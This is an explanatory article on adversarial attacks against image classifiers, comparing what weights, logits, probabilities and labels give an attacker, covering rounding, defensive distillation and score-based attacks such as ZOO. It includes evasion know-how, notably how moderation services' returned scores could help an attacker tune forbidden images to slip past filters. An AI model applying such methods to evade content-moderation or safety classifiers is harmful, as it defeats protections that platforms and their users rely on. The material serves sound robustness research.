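# Adversarial attacks that use a classifier's logits: what partial access to model outputs adds against defended classifiers

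## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the levels of access an attacker can have

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had recognized correctly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, dates the discovery to 2013, when Battista Biggio and colleagues, and then Christian Szegedy and colleagues, published gradient-based attacks on neural networks. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples".

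The difficulty of such an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output, while one who sees only the final answer has to work by trial and error. An attacker with intermediate access can send inputs and read the scores behind each answer, but can't see anything further inside the model. Many commercial services give their customers this intermediate access, because they return confidence values along with their predictions. Researchers have measured how much it helps an attacker mostly on image classifiers, and the results differ considerably when someone has tried to defend the classifier.

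### Logits, labels and the margin

A neural-network classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and computes one raw number for each class it knows. These numbers are the logits, written Z(x). They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the pᵢ sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) set out this notation, and most later work uses something close to it. "Scores" means any graded output that an attacker can read, whether logits, probabilities or some other confidence value.

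Take a classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. Suppose the logits are 5.0 for cat, 3.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The softmax gives 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the label is "cat". The attacker wants some other class to come out on top, so the quantity to watch is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. This is the margin:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

where y is the correct class and f_k(x) is the score of class k. In the example the margin is 1.5 in logits, or 0.63 in probabilities. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 4.2, 4.4 and 1.0, the margin becomes −0.2 and the label flips to "dog". The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the margin crosses zero at the same moment whichever scores the attacker reads. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use exactly this margin as the number their attack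 tries to push down.

Scores might help an attacker because they show whether a change to the input reduced the margin, even when the label stays the same. As the margin falls from 1.5 to −0.2, the label stays "cat" almost the whole time, during which an attacker who sees only labels gets the same answer whether or not a change helped.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if the classifier must output one particular wrong class t. In a targeted attack, t has to score higher than every other class, not just the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on t, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

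### Budgets for changing the input and for asking questions

Without some limit on the change, the attacker could simply replace the cat with a dog. Most research therefore fixes a perturbation budget ε and allows only inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars stand for a way of measuring distance, a norm. Two norms do most of the work. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which permits a large change in a few places or a small one everywhere. (A less common choice, L0, counts how many pixels changed.)

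Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are not comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, consists of 32-by-32 color images, so each image has 3,072 values. If an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 shifts every value by the full 0.03, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.66.

No norm matches human perception. Goodfellow shows this with examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The closest pair of different digits that he found under L2, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise that leaves a 4 readable measures 4.8, so the harmless change is larger under L2 than the change from a 4 to a 9. Under L∞ the noise measures only 0.3, while any two different digits are at least 0.76 apart. (He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.) Goodfellow therefore prefers L∞ for images. Carlini and Wagner attack under all three norms rather than choosing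 one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could make a standard network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game, useful in basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not a model of real security problems. Field evidence supports his view. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running an optimizer. Results under a norm budget measure how well a classifier resists a capable and patient opponent, but they do not predict what real attackers will try.

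An attacker without the weights also needs a query budget, the maximum number of inputs he may send to the target for each image he attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, list rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons to limit queries. Budgets vary widely. Andriushchenko and colleagues give their attack's standard schedule for 10,000 iterations of one query each. Suya and colleagues allow 100,000 queries in one comparison of targeted attacks. NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

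Two figures summarize most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors within its budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right under the attack. If a classifier recognizes 90 of 100 images and the attack makes it misclassify 45 of those, the success rate is 50 percent and the accuracy under attack is 45 percent. Some attacks have no fixed ε and look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. These attacks are compared by their average perturbation size, and a smaller average means a stronger attack.

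### What an attacker does with the weights

An attacker who has the weights can compute how changes to the input affect the classifier's loss L, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the same loss that the owner lowered in training by adjusting the weights. The gradient of L with respect to the input has one number per pixel value, and the attacker increases the value if that number is positive and decreases it if the number is negative.

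The quickest attack of this sort, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and corrects its course after each. The attacker starts from a random point inside the allowed region, computes the gradient there, and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the sign. If the result has left the region, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which under an L∞ budget just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Then the cycle begins again:

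xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

with Π for the step that brings the point back. Since the attacker raises the loss, the procedure is strictly an ascent; the name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent the standard attack for testing defenses in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They worried that the loss surface has many separate peaks and that a single run might stop at a poor one, so they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region would be, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than projected gradient descent. Adversarial training, in which the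 owner trains the classifier on attacked inputs, relies on the same conjecture.

The conjecture covers only attacks that follow gradients, on networks whose gradients are useful to an attacker. A defense can make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. Testing with projected gradient descent then overestimates the classifier's robustness. An attacker who uses only the classifier's output scores may be unaffected, because the attack doesn't need its gradients. This is the main reason an attacker with less access can sometimes do more damage than one with full access.

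### The levels of access

Six levels cover nearly all of the literature. The table runs from the most access to the least.

| Level of access | What the attacker gets for an input | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Any quantity the model computes | Follow the gradient directly |
| All logits | One unbounded number per class | Watch the margin move, in logits |
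| All probabilities | One number from 0 to 1 per class | Watch the margin move, in probabilities |
| Top-k scores | Scores of the k highest-ranked classes | Watch the margin only while the relevant classes are on the list |
| Label only | The name of the winning class | Check whether the input has crossed into another class |
| No queries | Nothing | Build the attack on another model and hope that it carries over |

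Score-based attacks query the model and use its logits, probabilities or top-k scores to guide the attack. The terms label-only, hard-label and decision-based all describe attacks that use only the label. A transfer attack is built on one model and used on another, which works because different models tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker may build it on a model somebody else has published, or on a substitute model trained to imitate the target, which gives the attacker gradients to follow.

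Each level of access, down to the label, contains the ones below it. Weights let the attacker compute logits, logits give probabilities, probabilities give the top few, and the top few give the label. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formalize this in *SoK* by modeling each kind of access as an oracle, which takes a query and returns information. (Both surveys take their title from "systematization of knowledge", a type of review article in security research.) One oracle dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second's answer from the first's on every input. The parameter oracle dominates the score oracle, which returns M(x), and the score oracle dominates the label oracle, which returns only argmax M(x).

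The levels of access no longer form a single order once other kinds of knowledge are included. An attacker can't derive a network's scores from its architecture without the weights, or its architecture from a list of scores, so by this test neither kind of knowledge makes an attacker strictly stronger than the other. The order also compares single answers and ignores how many queries an attacker can make. Fenaux and Kerschbaum let their query oracles carry a count of the queries left, but only experiments can settle whether a thousand score vectors help an attacker more than a hundred thousand labels. They conclude from the attacks they surveyed that information about the attacked model has an outsized effect on how well an attack works, though transfer attackers without it can do nearly as well if they know the training data or the training process.

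They also put logits and probabilities under a single oracle. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on adjusting models to new data while they are in use, separates the two and criticizes earlier work for conflating them. Its reason is that providers often publish only probabilities, because raw logits carry rich information about how the classes relate to one another, which makes a model easier to copy.

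Most deployed services give even less access. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, as Suya and colleagues point out, and an ordinary customer has no use for a score on each. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes. Language models raise the same issue, since they are in effect classifiers that choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a large vocabulary. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for auditing fine-tuned language models, hosts differ in whether they return the top scores, how many they return, and whether they supply log-probabilities or logits.

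When a classifier returns only its top few scores, how much this limits an attacker depends on the attack's goal. In an untargeted attack, the correct class starts at the top, so the two highest scores are enough to compute its margin over the runner-up. A targeted attack also needs the target class's score, which may not be among those returned at the start.

### A map of 164 attacks

Suya and colleagues produced the most thorough survey of attacks that don't need the model's weights. It covers 164 attacks on image classifiers published from 2014 to 2023, 102 of them at major security and machine-learning conferences. The survey sorts attacks by their assumptions about the attacker, along four dimensions, whereas earlier surveys grouped them by technique.

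Query access means that the attacker can try inputs on the target before sending the final one. A malware author may have no way to probe the victim's scanner. At the other extreme, an attacker might run the model on his own machine inside an encrypted hardware enclave, where he can't see the weights but can make as many queries as he likes. For attackers who can query, the next dimension is the granularity of the feedback, which can be the label, the top-k scores or the complete vector of scores. The remaining two dimensions describe the attacker's own data. Quality is how far that data overlaps with the target's training distribution (not at all, partly or completely), and quantity is whether there is enough of it to train a useful model.

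Downloaded models make it harder to classify attackers by the data they have. An attacker who practices on a published network may have no data and still benefit from the data used to train that network. Suya and colleagues count such an attacker as having no data of their own, and classify the attack by the published model's training data.

Combining the dimensions gives 24 settings, and the survey found no attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but it matches the target's only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since attackers can collect roughly similar pictures from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training set. The survey found only one attack designed for top-k scores, although this is the feedback that real services are most likely to give. Lack of interest may not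 fully explain this gap, because when Suya and colleagues adapted a stronger attack to top-k scores, it still mostly performed worse than an attack that uses only labels.

Some papers have tested a new attack against older ones that worked under tighter assumptions, and credited the new method with the difference. In one such case, Suya and colleagues gave the older, seemingly weaker attack the help of surrogate models (models on which the attacker practices), and the published ranking no longer held. Comparing attacks that read scores with attacks that read labels risks the same error. If the attackers have different perturbation budgets, numbers of queries or data, the gap between them may have little to do with the scores.

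### Seeing the model and knowing the defense

None of the four dimensions covers whether the attacker knows a defense is in place. The defense may be noise added to the input, a filter in front of the classifier, a detector beside it or a different way of training. Two attackers who see the same outputs can differ completely in what they know about the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that every defense be published with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. It argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

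Early research on detectors separated what an attacker knows about the defense from its access to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tests each detector against three adversaries, who differ only in what they know about the defense. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how the owner trained the detector, but does not have the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both networks together.

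*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) studies an attacker who can send inputs to a classifier and read its logits but has no access to its parameters. The attacker is unaware of any defense when the defense is meant to make the classifier itself more robust. In attacks on detectors, the attacker also knows that a detector is running and can see its decisions.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates defenses for language models, varies what the attacker can see but always assumes that the attacker knows the system's design. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cryptographic system is not safe if its safety depends on keeping its design secret. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defense is called an adaptive attack, and the attacker can have any level of access, from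 full weights to labels alone.

An attacker's knowledge of the defense affects how much a result proves. If an attacker who doesn't know about the defense breaks it by reading logits, the success can be attributed to the logits. When an adaptive attacker breaks it with the same logits, knowing the design also helps, and only a further test without the scores can show how much. Failure of an attack that ignores the defense is less informative, because a better-informed attacker with the same access might still have succeeded. Fenaux and Kerschbaum separate these factors by sorting an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defense.

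### The unreliable word "gray-box"

The usual terms, white-box, black-box and gray-box, mix up the two questions. Everyone agrees that an attacker with the weights and full knowledge of the system is white-box, but there is no agreement on what to call the rest. Goodfellow observed in 2018, under the heading "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks", that authors use "black box" inconsistently and often apply it to attacks with some gray-box access. He asked them to state exactly what access they grant, but the advice has had limited effect.

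Sources disagree on whether to call an attacker who sees logits or log-probabilities but no gradients white-box, gray-box or black-box. Hashemi and colleagues call this access gray-box, as does *Diff Mining*. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, use the same term for access to a language model's log-probabilities. Nasr and colleagues describe a black-box setting "with logits", and NIST also classifies attacks that use confidence scores or logits as black-box. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, recognize only two settings and count an attacker who sees "logits or gradients" as white-box. *Adapting in the Dark* calls access to logits gray-box and access to probabilities black-box.

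Other authors use "gray-box" in senses unrelated to scores. In NIST's taxonomy, for example, it covers an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, defines it similarly. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) uses it for an attacker who knows the network but not the defense. *Keep It Real* (2025), on defenses that clean up images by compressing them, uses it for an attacker who knows of the defense and can run inputs through it but cannot compute gradients through it. Even the "black-box" attacker in that paper may use the classifier's gradients, because the label describes only what the attacker knows about the defense.

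Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) use "gray-box" in yet another sense in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*. They make adversarial images on versions of a network saved partway through training and try them on the finished network. Under the levels above, this is a transfer attack, and the attacker reads no scores from the target.

| Source | What the attacker has | Name in the source |
|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Substitute Training* | Logits; no parameters | Gray-box |
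| *Diff Mining* | Output logits; no internals | Graybox |
| Park and colleagues | Log-probabilities; no gradients | Gray-box |
| *Adapting in the Dark* | Logits | Gray-box |
| *Adapting in the Dark* | Probabilities, with logits hidden | Black-box |
| Nasr and colleagues | Logits or probabilities; no gradients | Black-box (with logits) |
| NIST | Confidence scores or logits | Black-box, score-based |
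| Zhang and colleagues | Internal states such as logits or gradients | White-box |
| *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | Architecture without parameters, or similar data | Grey-box |
| *Keep It Real* | Use of the defense, without gradients through it | Gray-box |
| Vivek and colleagues | Partly trained versions of a network | Gray-box |

From here on, a gray-box attack is one that uses logits or other scores without access to weights or gradients. The term doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the defense, so that has to be stated separately for each attack.

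## What logits, probabilities and labels each reveal

In exact arithmetic, an attacker who sees all the probabilities instead of the logits loses almost nothing, because the probabilities determine the logits up to a single constant added to all of them. In practice, the two kinds of access can differ a great deal, because computers store numbers with limited precision and many services round them further.

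### Recovering logit differences from probabilities

Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula undoes most of it. Let S be the sum Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the same for every class. Then

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log S

and subtracting one class from another removes S:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

An attacker with the complete, unrounded probabilities therefore knows the difference between any two logits and lacks only the common constant, log S. Logits of 5.0, 3.5 and 1.0 for cat, dog and fox give the same probabilities as 105.0, 103.5 and 101.0, so the attacker can't tell which set the network computed. This rarely matters, since the margin is a difference between two logits.

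*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) relies on this identity. The attacker receives only probabilities and takes their logarithms to compute the logit margin. A provider who hides the logits but returns every probability at full precision withholds only one number per query. This gives little protection against copying unless the provider also rounds the probabilities or returns only some of them, because the information about how classes relate is in the differences between logits.

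Some classifiers divide their logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The difference between two log-probabilities is then (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T. Because T scales every difference by the same factor, the attacker can still see whether a change to the input reduced the margin. Some defenses change the factor at random from query to query, which makes this comparison harder.

### Saturation and rounding

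Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, with logits of 30 and 5. The probability of B is 1/(1 + e²⁵), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the probability of A is less than 1 by the same amount. In 32-bit arithmetic, a common format for neural networks, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer stores the probability of A as exactly 1. It stores the probability of B accurately, because the format keeps about seven significant digits for numbers this small. The attacker can then subtract the logarithms of the two stored probabilities, 0 and −25.0, to recover the gap of 25 between the logits.

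If a change to the image narrows the gap to 24, the probability of A is still exactly 1, while that of B rises to 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹. An attacker who sees only the top probability can detect no change until the gap falls to about 17.3. The softmax is saturated, meaning that large changes in the logits leave its top output unchanged. The runner-up's probability remains informative at much larger gaps, up to about 104, beyond which the 32-bit format stores it as 0.

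Rounding hides much smaller gaps. At four decimals, B's probability appears as 0.0000 until the gap falls to about 9.9, where the true value reaches 0.00005. An attacker starting from a gap of 25 must therefore close about 15 points before seeing any progress. At two decimals, the gap stays hidden until it falls below about 5.3.

| Logit of A minus logit of B | Probability of A in 32 bits | Probability of B in 32 bits | Both to four decimals | Label |
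|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0000, 0.0000 | A |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0000, 0.0000 | A |
| 9 | 0.999877 | 0.000123 | 0.9999, 0.0001 | A |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.7311, 0.2689 | A |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.2689, 0.7311 | B |

Rounding hinders attacks most on images that the classifier is sure about. B's probability, rounded to four decimals, stays at 0.0001 while the gap shrinks from 9.9 to 8.8, but close to the boundary a change of 0.0004 in the gap can change the last digit.

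Bhagoji and colleagues tried rounding scores to two decimals as a countermeasure on MNIST. Their basic attack changes one pixel at a time and compares the resulting scores. With steps of 0.01, it no longer produced adversarial examples. With steps of 1.0, the full range of a pixel, it succeeded on 7 percent of images, compared with 93 to 99 percent on unrounded scores, depending on the network. A version that repeats the procedure and changes pixels in groups of 100 reached 28 percent. Bigger steps change the scores enough for the difference to survive rounding, although they measure the slope less accurately. These attacks differed from the originals mainly in step size, so 28 percent is not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Bhagoji and colleagues also note that rounding can be a serious nuisance to legitimate customers who process the probabilities further, and that they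 knew of no provider that did it.

A service that returns log-probabilities can avoid saturation by computing zᵢ − log S directly from the logits, without first producing a tiny probability. A log-probability such as −25 is easy to store.

### Defensive distillation

One well-known early defense worked by saturating the softmax, although its inventors described its effect differently. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They adapted it from a method for compressing networks, in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. In the defensive version both networks have the same size, and the owner proceeds in four steps:

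1. Train the first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities. An image of a 7 might get 0.8 for "7" and 0.2 for "1".
3. Train the second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Deploy the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

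Defensive distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10, and it shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation had made the classifier smoother, and so less sensitive to small changes in the input. In a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut its success rate from 88 percent to less than 1.5 percent.

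Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane cause. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. After deployment, the softmax no longer divides them. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one. With logits this large, 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the probabilities of all classes but the top one to 0. It also rounds the gradient to 0, so an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities can't tell which way to change the input.

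Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by 100 again before applying the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, the attack reached its target class on 96.4 percent of the MNIST images and altered 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86 percent of the time against an undistilled network, but Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled networks.

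In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner then attacked the logits directly and succeeded on every image under all three norms. They concluded that distillation added almost no value. Their figures suggest a slightly larger benefit, since the average L2 perturbation for a random target class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

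Carlini and Wagner had the weights, but the saturation matters just as much to an attacker who only reads outputs. For most images, the 32-bit probabilities of a distilled network are a single 1 and nine 0s, so they reveal only the label. The network's logits still show every change in the margin. Hashemi and colleagues gave their attacker logits because they expected limited floating-point precision to hide the effect of slight noise on the probabilities.

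### What top-1 confidence and the label leave

Some classifiers return only the winning class and its probability p. With two classes this loses only precision, because the other probability must be 1 − p. With K > 2 classes, the attacker knows only the sum of the other probabilities, so the runner-up's probability could be anywhere from (1 − p)/(K − 1) to 1 − p. For p above one half, the logit margin therefore lies between log(p/(1 − p)) and log(p/(1 − p)) + log(K − 1).

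In the cat example, p is 0.8055 before rounding, which puts the margin between 1.42 and 2.11. The true margin is 1.5. The range would be 2.2 wide with ten classes and 6.9 wide with the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Top-1 confidence can also mislead an attacker about progress. If a change to the picture raises the logit of fox from 1.0 to 3.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the confidence in cat drops from 0.81 to 0.74, but dog is still the runner-up and cat's margin over dog is still 1.5.

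The label leaves only the sign of the margin: "cat" looks the same at 25 as at 0.001.

### Learning from values and learning from comparisons

An attacker who reads the margin can use its value, for instance to calculate how steeply the margin falls in some direction, or merely check which of two images has the smaller margin. In theory, such comparisons can help the attacker a great deal, though they seem much less informative than the values.

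Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied the general problem of minimizing an unknown function f of n variables with T queries. For an attack on CIFAR-10, f would be the margin and n would be 3,072. A value query returns f(x) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A comparison query takes two points, x and y, and returns which has the lower value. The answer is correct with probability at least

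½ + min{ δ₀, μ · |f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1) }

where δ₀ and μ are positive constants. If κ is 1, the comparison is equally reliable however close the two values are. If κ is greater than 1, close calls are harder. Comparing two values that each contain Gaussian noise corresponds to κ = 2.

The theorems assume that f is strongly convex, meaning it has a single valley and curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. They also assume a limit on how abruptly its slope can change. The table gives the expected error, which is how far f at the final point is above its minimum. The lower bounds hold for any algorithm in the worst case, and the last column gives the error that Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm achieves using only comparisons. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, and c stands for a constant that differs between entries.

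| Queries | No algorithm can beat | Their algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy values | (nσ²/T)^½ | (n³σ²/T)^½ |
| Comparisons, κ = 2 | (n/T)^½ | (n³/T)^½ |
| Comparisons, κ = 1 | exp(−cT/n) | exp(−c√(T/n)) |

The error falls as 1/√T with either noisy values or comparisons of noisy values, so having the values themselves doesn't improve the worst-case rate in T. With noisy gradients, the error can fall faster, as 1/T.

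This equality has limits. The algorithm's error is larger than the lower bound by a factor of n, so access to values might still greatly reduce the number of queries when there are thousands of pixels. The lower bound for values also comes from functions on a region that shrinks as T grows. For quadratic functions on a fixed region, value queries can achieve an error of order n²/T, which falls faster with T.

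Jamieson and colleagues use a simple algorithm that picks one of the n variables at random and searches for the lowest point along that direction. It uses comparisons to find an interval containing this point, then halves the interval with further comparisons until it is small enough, before picking another variable. If the answers are unreliable, it repeats each comparison until the result is reliable enough.

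An undefended classifier normally gives the same image the same scores every time, so comparisons based on its full-precision scores are almost always right. The algorithm then needs roughly n · log²(1/e) queries to reach an error of e. Jamieson and colleagues note that without noise, methods that use exact values can also match gradient methods up to a modest factor that depends on n.

None of these guarantees carries over directly to attacks on neural networks. A strongly convex function has one lowest point, whereas Mądry and colleagues' runs of projected gradient descent ended at many points far apart. The algorithm's guarantee also assumes that the search can go anywhere, while an attacker must stay within a perturbation budget. But the attacker doesn't need to find the minimum and can stop as soon as the margin is negative. The theory still gives a reason to expect that an attack could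 work well with scores that are only good enough to rank two images.

A label cannot replace a comparison query, which gives the sign of f(y) − f(x) for any two points the attacker chooses. A label gives only the sign of f(x), so it compares one point with the fixed value zero. Suppose one small change to a cat picture lowers the margin f from 1.5 to 1.4 and another raises it to 1.6. The label is "cat" for both, but a comparison shows the attacker to keep the first change.

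The difference between what logits and labels reveal is greatest at the start of an attack. A small random change to the input lowers the margin about half the time, so the attacker can't predict whether it will and learns something by checking. The label almost certainly stays the same, so checking it reveals almost nothing. Labels become informative only near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip them, so label-only attacks search for the boundary first.

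### What deployed services return

Content-moderation services face adversaries who want forbidden images to pass. In 2026, four large providers give their customers quite different amounts of information.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes the most detailed output. The service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, plus an overall flag. In the sample response, for a frame from a war film, the score for violence is 0.8599265510337075 and the score for sexual content is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, with no sign of rounding. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the same kinds of output and adds that the service is free within certain rate limits.

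The sample scores add up to more than 1 because an image can belong to several categories at once, so they can't come from a single softmax. The relevant margin is the distance between a category's score and the threshold for flagging it. If a service computes each score separately with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as is common for overlapping categories, then log(p/(1 − p)) gives the exact logit, with no unknown additive constant.

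Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, returns a numerical confidence for each moderation label it finds, but by default it leaves out labels with confidence below 50 percent. An attacker trying to remove a label can still watch its confidence fall until the label disappears. The default would hinder an attacker trying to make a harmless image trigger a label, because the score he needs is missing at first. Customers can change the minimum, and for bulk jobs they can set it to any value from 0 to 100, according to Amazon's *MediaAnalysisDetectModerationLabelsConfig* page.

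Google and Microsoft return words or levels instead of fine-grained scores. Google's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* covers five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. The customer gets a likelihood for each category on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google (2016) explained in a Japanese blog post that the underlying network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, so the scale rounds that score very coarsely. Microsoft grades text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high.

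| Service | What the customer gets | Nearest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Flags and scores for all 13 categories | All scores |
| Amazon Rekognition | Confidence for labels above a minimum, 50 percent by default | Top scores |
| Google SafeSearch | One of five likelihoods for each of five categories | Between scores and labels |
| Microsoft content filter | One of four severity levels for each of four categories | Between scores and labels |

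Levels still give an attacker more information than a yes-or-no answer. In its blog post, Google suggested that a customer might check by hand only the images rated "possible" or higher. To avoid that check, an image that starts at "very likely" has to drop to "unlikely", and the attacker sees two intermediate levels on the way.

Someone who uploads an image to a website usually sees only whether the site accepts it, even if the site's moderation service returns detailed scores. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that an attacker can become a customer of the same service, use its scores to prepare the image, and then use the image against any other customer. He may not know the website's threshold, so he would want a score well below the usual threshold. Full scores, unlike a bare flag, let him check how far below it the image scores.

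## Attacks that steer by the returned scores

An attacker who can read a classifier's scores but not its weights can use the scores in two ways. In gradient estimation, the attacker measures how steeply the margin changes around the current image, then takes the same kind of step as an attacker with the weights. In random search, the attacker makes a random change, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the margin fell. The best-known attacks of both kinds date from 2017 to 2020, and researchers tested them mainly on undefended classifiers. Their success rates are now out of date, but the algorithms still show what an attacker can do with scores and how many queries the attacker needs.

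### One pixel value at a time

Let f be the margin, which the attacker wants to lower. To find out how f depends on a single pixel value, he raises the value by a small amount h and queries the classifier, then lowers it by h and queries again. The slope is the difference between the two margins divided by the distance between the two points:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where eᵢ is an image with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. If the margin is 1.5002 with the value raised by 0.001 and 1.4998 with it lowered by 0.001, the slope is 0.2, so the attacker should lower the value. Doing this for every pixel value gives him the whole gradient, at two queries per value.

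| Image | Pixel values | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 28×28, gray (MNIST) | 784 | 1,568 |
| 32×32, color (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 224×224, color | 150,528 | 301,056 |
| 299×299, color | 268,203 | 536,406 |

Each gradient is good for one step, and a difficult attack can take hundreds of steps.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used these slopes in *ZOO* to run Carlini and Wagner's attack without access to the model's weights. The name stands for zeroth-order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attacker sees probabilities and takes their logarithms before computing the margin. Chen and colleagues found this step essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class.

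On CIFAR-10, ZOO did almost as well as the original attack, which uses the model's weights. When any wrong class counted as success, both attacks succeeded on every image, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.20 for ZOO and 0.18 for the original. An attacker with enough queries could therefore use scores nearly as effectively as weights.

ZOO required shortcuts to handle large images. In each round, it estimates the gradient for only 128 pixel values and changes those values. It can also search for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With both shortcuts and a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, ZOO fooled the ImageNet network Inception-v3 on 88.9 percent of 150 photographs. The average perturbation was about three times as large as that of an attack that used the network's weights.

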